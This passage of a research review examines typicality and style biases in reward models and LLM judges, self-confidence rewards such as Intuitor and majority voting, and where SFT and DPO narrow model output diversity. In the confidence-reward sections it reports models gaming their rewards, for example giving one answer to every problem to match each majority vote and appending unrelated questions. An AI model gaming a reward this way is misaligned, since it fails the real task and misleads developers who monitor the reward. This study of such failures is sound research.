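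On sentences generated from structured data, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 13B. On corrections of grammatical errors, it was 0.43 and 0.21. GPT-3.5's figures rely on Llama 2's probabilities because its own weren't available. In the first task, GPT-3.5's bias was 0.26 for fluency but 0.43 for relevance and 0.40 for whether the text covered all the data. The bias was therefore larger on the criteria for which predictable wording should matter least, so it is hard to explain as a reward for good writing.

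Ohi and colleagues reduced the bias by putting eight strongly biased examples, with the correct human scores, into the judge's prompt. On the first task, Llama 2's correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.02, but GPT-3.5's fell only from 0.38 to 0.32. Both judges' scores also moved closer to the human ones.

A more recent study, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), compared pairs of answers that could be in different languages. The judge tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity. Its preference had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log-perplexity, so predictability accounted for perhaps a tenth to a sixth of the variation. Language also influenced the judge, which was more inclined to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese, even for the same perplexity difference.

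### Whether familiarity explains self-preference

A model usually assigns high probability to its own writing, so a judge that favours predictable text would also appear to favour its own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for self-preference on pairs from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models. GPT-4 as judge agreed with the human vote 94.5% of the time when people had preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other answer. The difference, 0.52, is the paper's measure of self-preference, and it was the highest of the eight judges tested.

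That figure overstates the bias. People chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, or 88%, and GPT-4 chose its own in 2,012, or 90%. A judge that picked GPT-4's answer at random 88% of the time would favour it no more often than people did, but would still score 0.75 on this measure.

Their perplexity analysis is more useful. They grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then compared each judge's choices with people's choices within each group. Four of the six models they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, as did several Llama models they added later. Most of the six treated their own answers and other models' answers alike when perplexity was equal.

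Familiarity could therefore explain self-preference, but Wataoka and colleagues could not test this on GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference, because they had no access to its probabilities. Several of the models they did test showed almost no self-preference.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models score sets of story constraints. Models had picked each set from a shared pool, so the wording didn't reflect any model's style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had picked each set. It returned when labels were added, because judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, even when the label was false. The result without labels fits the familiarity explanation, although choosing constraints is very different from writing an answer.

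### Responses on which people disagree

Typicality can act as a tie-breaker only between responses that people like about equally, so it matters how reward models and judges score such responses. Jiang and colleagues collected an unusually large number of ratings per response to study this. For 50 open-ended prompts with 15 responses each, they had 25 people rate each response, and then had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs. They compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models and four automated judges, and with perplexities from 56 language models.

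All three kinds of score tracked human ratings less well when responses were similar in quality, and even less well when the raters disagreed with each other. *Play Favorites* (2025) similarly found that judges agreed more with people on criteria where people agreed more with each other, such as completeness and helpfulness.

Part of this drop is probably statistical, because a narrower range of ratings lowers a correlation even if the judge is just as accurate. Responses of similar quality have, by construction, similar average ratings. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings on a full set, the correlation falls to about 0.28 on a subset with half the spread in human ratings and errors of the same size. Selecting for disagreement has a similar effect. If 25 ratings are spread evenly over a five-point scale, their average has to be 3, so the most contested responses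 all have averages near 3.

The result still matters for training. Jiang and colleagues point out that a reward model may give quite different scores to two responses that people like equally, and training then favours one for no good reason. With a small β, such errors would narrow a model's outputs, though not necessarily towards conventional answers.

The perplexity scores are also evidence against the tiebreaker idea. If raters mostly use typicality to choose between equally good responses, likelihood should predict ratings rather well among those responses, but Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. The narrow range weakens this evidence, but their 500 pairs, with 25 votes each, would be a better test of the idea than HelpSteer.

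### Style as a separate bias

Reward models also favour particular ways of writing. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They used a language model to strengthen each feature in answers to 100 questions while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They also rewrote the original answers, so that both answers in a pair had been through the same process. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice was used.

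Reward models and automated judges chose a different answer from the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The four reward models did so more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on structure, because people liked lists too. Automated judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

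Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of this to the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair had a list-like structure, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models scored structured rewrites higher 89.5% of the time, but a model could reach a rate that high without exaggerating the preference in the labels. If it learned that preference exactly, it would give lists a reward lead of 0.64, so it would always score the list higher when two answers were otherwise identical.

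The exaggeration happens later, when training optimises the reward. With β at 0.1, a reward lead of 0.64 multiplies the odds of a structured answer by about 600. Training could therefore turn a mild preference among raters into a fixed format in the model's answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues manipulated style rather than likelihood, so this isn't quite the bias that Zhang and colleagues describe. A base model can probably predict vague, general statements easily, but dense jargon may well be harder. A reward model could therefore favour improbable text and still narrow a policy's outputs by pushing every answer into the same register.

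Further training the reward models on pairs that mark the exaggerated rewrite as worse reduced their conflict with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5% of judgements. Their overall score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed about the same. A known stylistic bias can therefore be reduced with little loss in overall performance, though nearly a third of the judgements still conflicted with the human majority.

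### Do readers reward novelty?

The lean towards typical text might disappear on creative work if people valued originality strongly enough. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 human-written short stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked 115 readers and one automated judge, Llama 3.3 70B, to rate the stories on eleven qualities, such as creativity, novelty and surprise, without revealing who had written them.

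The readers saw little difference between the two sets. The models' stories scored significantly higher only for authenticity and elaboration, while the human stories had a small, non-significant lead for surprise. The judge scored the models' stories higher on all eleven qualities and gave every one of those stories a perfect 5 for creativity.

Readers valued novelty in the sense that their creativity ratings correlated most strongly with their ratings for novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with elaboration and were unrelated to its own scores for surprise.

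Readers gave slightly lower ratings on almost every quality to stories with less probable wording, as measured by perplexity. The strongest correlation was −0.23, for effectiveness. The judge's scores also fell as perplexity rose, on all eleven qualities, and the relationship was stronger for novelty and originality than for surprise or creativity. Among the models' stories alone, the judge did not favour low perplexity. Part of the overall pattern may therefore be a preference for the models' style, although the judge gave nearly every story full marks, which left little variation to analyse.

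These results fit together if readers want new ideas in readable prose. A story that tells a strange idea in plain sentences can have low perplexity, so a reader who enjoys it would look like someone who prefers typical text in a likelihood analysis. This is a problem for any study that uses likelihood as a proxy for conventionality, including the HelpSteer one.

Each story got only about two ratings, and the readers weren't professional writers. Experienced writers and editors might well penalise familiar phrasing more heavily than they did. The readers were also 91% native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in translation. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, which could have made them read more like a model's work and hidden a preference for either kind.

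### From ratings to training outcomes

Rating data can show that labels favour text to which a particular model assigns high probability, and a developer can use this to judge whether a filter would make that bias worse. The data alone are not enough to predict what a trained model will do, because that also depends on whether the reward model learns the bias and applies it to responses that no rater has seen, on β, and on how long training runs.

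There is also a mismatch between the model that defines typicality and the one that anchors training. Zhang and colleagues measured α with base models, whereas preference training usually starts from a model that has been through SFT. If the reward contains a bonus for likelihood under the base model, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta} \exp\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

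This becomes the γ formula only if the two models are the same. If SFT has shifted the reference model towards an answer that is rare in ordinary text, such as a polite opening phrase, a bias towards typical text would counteract that shift. When both models favour the same answer, as in the river example, the two factors reinforce each other.

Researchers could test the effect of favouring likely text directly by training two policies on the same response pairs, with the labels adjusted so that the more likely response wins 58% of the time for one policy and 50% for the other, and everything else held fixed. Zhang and colleagues did not train models on the HelpSteer ratings, so the inference from their α to less varied chatbot output rests on the formula.

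## Experiments that reward the model's own confidence

If a one-sided filter drops every label in which the less likely response won, the remaining labels contain only the model's own ranking. Training on them amounts to rewarding the model for its confidence. Several groups have done this deliberately, mostly on maths problems, because it requires no raters or answer key. Their experiments show what happens when likelihood is the only training signal.

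### The rewards

One such reward is the average log-likelihood per token, $\bar{\ell}(y \mid x)$, computed under the policy in training. Researchers call it whole-response or trajectory-level entropy. Another, token entropy, uses the full distribution over possible next tokens instead of the token the model picked:

$$r_{\mathrm{token}}(x, y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v).$$

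Self-certainty measures how far each of those distributions is from $U$, the uniform distribution over the vocabulary:

$$r_{\mathrm{self}}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method whose only reward is self-certainty. Self-certainty depends heavily on how thoroughly the model rules out unlikely tokens, so it can rank distributions differently from entropy. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a self-certainty of 2.08. Probabilities of 49.9%, 49.9%, 0.1% and 0.1% give a higher score, 2.42, although the model is split evenly between two tokens.

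The fourth reward is a majority vote, in which a response earns 1 if its final answer is the most common among the model's samples and 0 otherwise.

The log-likelihood reward penalises an unusual word choice directly, while token entropy and self-certainty do not. Suppose a model has written "time is a" and picks "pickpocket" over "river". The log-likelihood reward falls because "pickpocket" was improbable. Token entropy and self-certainty are the same at that word for either noun, since both nouns come from the same distribution, so any difference must come from how predictable the rest of the response is. Even so, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove under simplifying assumptions that training on any of the three rewards lowers the policy's entropy.

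### Early gains and later decline

In its first results, Intuitor did as well on maths as GRPO with correct answers, and its models also did well at writing code and following instructions. *No Free Lunch* then followed five small models over 80 training steps on a set of 7,500 maths problems. The table shows their accuracy on MATH500, a separate test of 500 problems, when self-certainty was the reward.

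| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |

The other two rewards gave more erratic results. On Qwen2.5 3B, training broke down by step 20 with whole-response entropy and by step 40 with token entropy. On Qwen3 4B, token entropy raised MATH500 accuracy from 59.1% to 78.8%, but accuracy on harder competition problems fell from 50.0% to 30.8%.

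Most of the early gain came from better formatting. Before training, Qwen2.5 3B gave 291 correct answers on MATH500, but 31 of them didn't count because they were in the wrong format. At step 20 it gave 289 correct answers, with one in the wrong format. By step 40 it gave only 235, so the later decline was a real loss of ability.

*No Free Lunch* attributes that loss to the disappearance of words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to occur where several continuations are plausible. Their frequency in Qwen3 1.7B's responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034. In one example, the untrained model found the right answer to a problem and then kept checking until it ran out of space. Late in training, the same model added five coefficients incorrectly and gave its wrong answer without checking. Some reduction in hesitation was useful, but the reward continued to reduce it beyond that point.

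Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded a more extreme decline in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. When they trained Qwen3 1.7B with Intuitor, its accuracy on MATH validation problems fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. They report that the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct also fell to zero, while its self-certainty rose from 33.3 to 36.0. Other Intuitor runs in the paper declined much less, including one that peaked at 69.7% and finished at 62.7%.

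Discarding responses at random didn't solve the problem. When Lu and colleagues dropped 10%, 20% or 40% of them before each update, accuracy still peaked at about 73% and then fell to zero, 3% and 15% respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, but accuracy fell sharply in all three.

Longer training also changed what the models wrote. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B for about six passes through the same kind of maths data. With self-certainty as the reward, the model learned to add new, unrelated questions to the end of its answers. With either entropy reward, it repeated itself without solving the problem. Over the whole run, the rewards were almost uncorrelated with accuracy, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed these failures.

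All three studies included a KL penalty, with β at 0.005. A rough calculation for the log-likelihood reward suggests why the penalty didn't help. As with weights taken from the current policy, mixtures of equally good responses are stable only if λ, the coefficient on the log-likelihood, is below β. Averaging the log-likelihood over 1,000 tokens gives a λ of 0.001, which is below β. But GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and if that is 0.05, the effective λ becomes 0.02, four times β. As the responses grow more alike, the standard deviation shrinks and the effective λ rises further.

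### When confidence helps

As the theory of sharpening predicts, He and colleagues found that confidence rewards help when the model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, and fail badly when it isn't. Lu and colleagues give an example in which the same reward first helps and then harms. A model starts with an 80% chance of a common wrong response, a 19% chance of the right one and a 1% chance of a rare wrong one. The text that follows is most predictable after the rare wrong response, less so after the right one and least so after the common wrong one. Training on self-certainty first raises the chance of a correct response to about 52%, then lowers it towards zero as the rare response comes to dominate.

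The model therefore ends up giving the response it originally considered least likely, which is narrow but not conventional.

A second condition is that the model starts out uncertain. *No Free Lunch* tested this by averaging the parameters of a base model and its instruction-trained version in different proportions. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-trained model improved clearly, whereas the 20% mixture and the instruction-trained model gained little or nothing. This drop in improvement is surprisingly abrupt, because the 15% and 20% mixtures had similar initial entropies of 0.489 and 0.436. Mixtures closer to the instruction-trained model probably also made fewer formatting mistakes at the start. Since fixing those mistakes accounts for much of the early gain, the experiment doesn't show that the gain depends on entropy itself.

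Knowledge of the subject may help too. Qwen2.5 1.5B Math, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, was the only model in the table that kept improving, though it might still decline after step 80.

Engineering choices seem to affect when collapse occurs, although He and colleagues conclude that the timing depends on the starting model and not on these choices. Lu and colleagues kept self-certainty as the only source of reward but compared responses at ten levels, from their most certain tokens to their least certain. A response earned a reward only if it won at least eight of the ten comparisons against at least three quarters of the other responses. They also left short responses out of the updates. In one experiment, accuracy peaked at 73.4% and was still 72.7% at the end. The main runs lasted only 115 steps, so the method may delay collapse without preventing it,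 but even a delay would mean that engineering choices affect the timing.

### Majority votes and lost alternatives

A model's accuracy on a single attempt can rise while it loses other ways of reaching the answer. Researchers detect this by comparing pass@1, the accuracy of one attempt, with pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of sixteen attempts is right. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 4B Base with a majority-vote method called TTRL. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 12.1%, but pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 23.2%.

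When they trained on the AIME problems themselves, still without the answers, both figures were 16.7%. For the two to be equal, the model must have been either always right or always wrong on each problem. This qualifies another finding by He and colleagues, that confidence rewards are safe to use on small datasets because accuracy doesn't collapse. Accuracy did improve on the AIME set, which has only 30 problems, but repeated attempts no longer solved any problems that a single attempt didn't.

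Rewarding a model for matching the majority vote can also lead it to give the same answer to different problems. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the distinct final answers in each training batch. As accuracy collapsed, the count fell until the model gave the same answer to every problem in a batch, and even across batches. A model that always gives the same answer matches every majority, so it earns the full reward whatever the question. Ye and colleagues prevented this by leaving the answer's tokens out of the update, so that training could change only the reasoning before them. They also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to each answer's share of the samples. Training then remained stable, and Qwen2.5 7B averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained with correct answers.

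EVOL-RL, the method introduced in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, keeps the vote but adds a reward for novelty. An embedding model compares the reasoning in each response with the reasoning in the others. If $\bar{s}_i$ is the average similarity of response $i$ to responses on its own side of the vote, and $m_i$ is its similarity to the closest response on either side, its novelty is

$$u_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{s}_i + m_i\right).$$

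The method rescales novelty to run from 0 to 1 separately for responses that agree with the majority and those that disagree. Responses that agree then receive rewards between 0.5 and 1, and those that disagree receive rewards between −1 and −0.5. A more novel response can therefore outscore a less novel one in the same group, but a response that disagrees with the majority never outscores one that agrees.

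The majority vote alone, like a reward for correct answers, gives a policy the same score whether it keeps one solution or several. EVOL-RL adds a small bonus for solutions that differ, so a policy scores higher if it keeps several. In the setup where TTRL reduced pass@16 to 23.2%, EVOL-RL raised it to 47.6% and raised pass@1 to 20.7%.

The novelty term explains only part of EVOL-RL's gain. The method also includes an entropy bonus and a looser limit on how much an update can raise a rare response's probability. When the researchers trained on MATH-500 and removed one component at a time, AIME pass@16 fell from 43.2% to 27.0% without novelty and to 31.8% without the looser limit. When they trained on the AIME problems, removing novelty lowered pass@16 the least of the three, from 40.9% to 35.6%, while removing the looser limit lowered it to 26.7%. These results give good support for combining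 all three components, but the importance of novelty depends on the training data.

### Likelihood over-optimisation in DPO

An earlier study found a milder form of the same trade-off in training on preference pairs. DPO rewards only an increase in the chosen response's likelihood relative to the rejected one's, so both can become less likely during training. Many developers considered this a defect, and some, including Llama 3.1's, added a loss that keeps the chosen response's likelihood high.

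Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, questioned whether the likelihood of chosen responses should be kept high. They trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 35-billion-parameter model with DPO and two related methods, trying six settings of each method's main parameter. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots. Models that gave the chosen responses a moderate likelihood usually did best. Slightly lower likelihood was associated with more diverse outputs, and higher likelihood with better recall of facts on two sets of trivia questions.

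Shi and colleagues measured diversity by counting distinct word sequences across answers to different prompts, which doesn't show whether a model would give varied answers to one prompt. For variety within a prompt, they used the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens rather than sampling repeated answers. Most of the comparisons also changed likelihood by changing β or a similar parameter, which affects much else in training. Their strongest evidence comes from adding the likelihood-raising loss in different amounts. Diversity again tended to be lower where likelihood was higher, and the extra loss had little effect on performance when it left likelihood unchanged.

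They also identified two signs that likelihood had fallen too far. In DPO, the entropy of the top ten tokens rose at first, then began to fall, often at about the same time as answer quality. In a method with a different loss, the sign was a fall in the total probability of those ten tokens, which made irrelevant words more likely.

The later confidence experiments pushed likelihood in the opposite direction and much further. Lu and colleagues found that the most frequent word's average share of a response rose from 9.1% at Intuitor's best checkpoint to 11.5% at its last, so the wording became more repetitive. Falling entropy is a less useful warning in such training because entropy falls from the start, even while accuracy is still improving, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop.

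### Adding an outside signal

Methods such as WPO still use labels from outside the model, so the closest evidence comes from combining confidence with an independent reward. In *PRISM*, that reward comes from a process reward model, a second model that checks the steps of a solution. The method computes advantages for each reward separately and adds them:

$$A = \gamma A_{\mathrm{self}} + A_{\mathrm{process}},$$

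where γ sets the influence of self-certainty. After six passes through the data, Intuitor had lowered Qwen2.5 3B's MATH-500 accuracy from 57.8% to 12.4%. The combined reward raised it to 63.6%, compared with 62.0% for the process reward alone and 67.2% for training with correct answers. The two signals corrected different faults. With only the process reward, the model stopped putting its final answer in the required format, and self-certainty restored that habit.

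An outside signal wasn't always needed to improve accuracy. With Qwen2.5 7B and a different set of problems, Intuitor alone raised MATH-500 accuracy from 61.4% to 69.8%, although the model's score on easier school problems fell from 57.1% to 46.6%.

These results suggest that a modest likelihood term is much safer when another signal can oppose it, and that methods become riskier as their labels depend more on the current policy. PLC-DPO, which lets the policy reverse labels, is therefore closer to a majority vote than WPO is.

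The accuracy figures apply less well to open-ended requests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that creative writing can have several valid outcomes, and that an output's likelihood is not the probability that it is correct. These experiments measured variety, using metrics such as pass@16 and counts of distinct answers, on problems with one right answer. Ghimire and colleagues state that they did not test open-ended settings.

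Majority voting would suit such requests particularly poorly. A variant described by He and colleagues needs no exact answer to match, because it groups responses by meaning and rewards each one by its group's share of the samples. If 87 of 100 metaphors for time are about rivers, each of those earns 0.87, and a single metaphor about a pickpocket earns 0.01. EVOL-RL's novelty term would reward the more original river metaphors, but all of them would still score above the pickpocket metaphor.

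## Where in training the narrowing appears

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before preference training, so a likelihood weight or filter can act only on the variety that remains after SFT. Researchers can estimate how much remains by comparing checkpoints of the same model, one from each stage.

### The first comparisons

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with RLHF for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions. The researchers sampled sixteen outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured variety in wording, meaning and logic. For logic, they used a second model to classify whether sentences from different outputs contradicted or implied each other.

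Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF models gave much less varied answers to the same input than SFT models did. Their answers to different inputs were also more alike, but this difference was smaller and appeared only on some measures. The RLHF models did better on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles after training on Reddit posts, so the researchers described the result as a trade-off between diversity and generalisation.

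This comparison starts from the SFT model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed, though later papers often cite it as evidence that RLHF causes narrowing. On the instruction task, the SFT model may already have been narrow, because it had learned from answers by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured each step of a controlled pipeline. SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs, so the stage that appears responsible for narrowing depends partly on which kind of variety is measured.

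### Three routes through Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues did include the base model. They studied thirteen 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints on fifteen tasks, ranging from maths and code to summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled sixteen answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any reasoning text, so they measured only the final answers.

The checkpoints follow three routes from one base model. The Think route starts with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct route trains the model to answer directly, using SFT data from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both routes continue with DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows how each stage changed average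 embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's value.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Think had less diversity left after SFT, but that explains only part of the difference, because DPO also removed a larger share of what remained on the Instruct route (37%) than on the Think route (11%). Karouzos and colleagues suggest that in a collapsed model the chosen and rejected responses both lie near the model's most likely answer, which leaves DPO little contrast to learn from. This is hard to reconcile with DPO's use of pairs from a fixed dataset and a margin that starts at zero for every pair, however narrow the model is.

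Instruct's preference dataset was also larger, and it added multi-turn conversations and response pairs judged by a GPT model. Automated judges often rate predictable text higher, so those labels may have contributed to the narrowing, but the study didn't test this.

The SFT figures have a more serious confound. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, and recovered a median of 40% of that loss. The figure of −38 therefore combines the earlier loss with the partial recovery, and doesn't show how the Instruct data would have affected the base model directly. The recovery does show that further fine-tuning on different data can restore some variety, which may be more useful to a developer who already has a narrow model.

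Karouzos and colleagues credit the breadth of Instruct's data and advise developers to collect fine-tuning examples from several differently trained models. The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the number of sources, because the two datasets also differ in format and content. Both routes ended with about the same amount of variety, so broader data may only delay the loss.

A base model often strays from the task, which increases the distance between its answers without adding useful variety. Part of the large drop in variety at SFT therefore comes from the model learning to answer the question.

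RL-Zero's 93% for variety is less impressive because its training changed the model's performance little. The base model solved 56% of the school maths problems in GSM8K on its first attempt. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, and Think solved 93%. A judge rated RL-Zero's stories about as highly as the base model's. On the Instruct route, where the model had already been through SFT and DPO, the reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K. Starting with reinforcement learning preserved variety in this experiment, but mostly in models that were not much better than the base model.

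Suppressing the reasoning Think produces before it answers sharply reduced its accuracy on the harder maths and coding problems but hardly changed the variety of its answers. The reasoning was therefore not what made the answers alike, though stories were a partial exception and became slightly more varied without it.

### Removing mistakes and losing alternatives

Karouzos and colleagues separate the loss of good alternatives from the removal of mistakes by comparing the average distance over all sixteen answers, $D_a$, with the distance over the correct ones, $D_c$. The share of the loss that persists among correct answers is

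$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}.$$

If training lowers $D_a$ from 0.30 to 0.10 and $D_c$ from 0.20 to 0.10, half the drop in $D_a$ comes from narrowing among correct answers and half from removing mistakes.

On three sets of maths problems, the share was between 57% and 64%, compared with 38% on short programming problems and 83% on instructions with checkable formats. On HumanEval, another programming test, it was below 10%.

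The HumanEval figure probably depends on the embedding model, which was built for ordinary text. When programs were compared by structure, Think's correct HumanEval solutions had a diversity of 0.53, while correct solutions from the base and RL-Zero models had a diversity of 0.89 on a different set of problems. The comparison is therefore loose, but it is a reason to doubt that Think lost so little diversity.

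The method also requires at least two correct answers to a prompt. Base models solve fewer problems, so their $D_c$ is probably computed on easier problems than the trained models'. This could bias the share in either direction. Comparing the models only on problems that both solved at least twice would remove the difference.

Losing correct alternatives makes repeated sampling less useful. On GSM8K, taking the most common of sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think had little room to improve there, so comparing models of equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on maths both solved about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7.

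These losses are larger than the simplest theory predicts. In that theory, correct answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions at the closed-form optimum. Unequal rewards and the probability multiplier could both have concentrated the answers, but most of Think's loss happened during SFT, before any reward was used, so the most likely cause on that route is the fine-tuning data.

### How much DPO removes

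Fortier and colleagues also found that answers were already very similar after SFT. They sampled fifty responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, using Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models in two sizes each. The prompts with the most uniform answers after SFT nearly always had the most uniform answers after later stages too. They left out base models, which need special prompts, so the comparison can't show how much of the similarity SFT created.

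They describe DPO's further effect as modest, which is fair for Olmo 3 but not for Tülu 3. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, average similarity rose from 0.706 after SFT to 0.802 after DPO. Embedding distance, which is one minus similarity, fell from 0.294 to 0.198, so DPO removed about a third of the variety left after SFT.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the narrowing to DPO instead. The main evidence comes from Zephyr 7B, whose developers took the base version of Mistral 7B and trained it first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. Liu sampled ten short answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after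 DPO.

Those percentages amount to three and eight questions. The average number of groups per question uses all the data, and it fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. Average next-token entropy gives more support to Liu's conclusion, because it fell from 1.175 to 1.055 at SFT and then to 0.776 at DPO, with more than two thirds of the drop at DPO. On balance, DPO was an important cause of narrowing in Zephyr, but not the only one.

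When Liu repeated the test on Tülu 3 8B, the average number of groups fell from 9.46 to 9.02 at SFT and rose to 9.31 after the later stages. Liu concludes that the effect of DPO depends on the training recipe. That may be true, but Fortier and colleagues found a large loss at DPO in the same model family. The different prompts and measures could explain some of the conflict. Grouping by character pairs can separate answers that express the same idea in different words. In a separate test of Qwen3 14B on all 790 questions, Liu found that all ten answers formed a single group on 40% of questions when grouped by character pairs and 79% when grouped by embeddings.

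The single-group rate also depends on answer length. Raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut Qwen3 14B's rate from 32% to 8% on a subset of fifty questions. Users often want the answers to this test's questions to agree. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model said all ten times that they pass harmlessly through the body.

The table compares how much of the variety remaining after SFT was lost during DPO, calculated from each study's published averages. The poem figures come from Zhang and colleagues' measurements of Tülu 3 70B.

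| Model | Test | Measure | Removed by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Fifteen tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | Embedding distance | 11% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Fifteen tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | Embedding distance | 37% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Open-ended prompts (Fortier and colleagues) | Embedding distance | 15% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Open-ended prompts (Fortier and colleagues) | Embedding distance | 13% |
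| Tülu 3 8B | Open-ended prompts (Fortier and colleagues) | Embedding distance | 33% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Open-ended prompts (Fortier and colleagues) | Embedding distance | 32% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Poems (Zhang and colleagues) | Embedding distance | 48% |
| Zephyr 7B | Factual questions (Liu) | Groups of similar wording | 7% |

In the models researchers have measured, SFT usually removes the largest share of the base model's variety, but DPO can still remove up to half of what remains. In Tülu 3, DPO reduced variety most on open-ended requests. Typicality bias should matter most for those requests, although these comparisons can't distinguish its effect from any other effect of DPO.

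### Which metaphors fine-tuning can teach

Knowing the training stage at which narrowing appears doesn't tell us where a model's favourite answer came from. SFT might amplify an answer the base model already favoured or introduce a new one. Fortier and colleagues tested this by adding chosen metaphors to a small fine-tuning dataset.

In one experiment, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 950 general examples and thirty added metaphors, which taught the format "X is a Y" without using any of the topics under study. This was enough to bring out favourites. In the version that updated all the model's parameters, 57% of metaphors about time compared it to a river, although no river appeared in the added examples.

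Next they added one metaphor to the dataset for each of five topics. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison made up 48% to 92% of later samples. When it used the model's sixth most common comparison, the figure was 1% to 12%. Food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake, didn't appear. The sandwich metaphor took hold only when the dataset contained five to seven copies of it.

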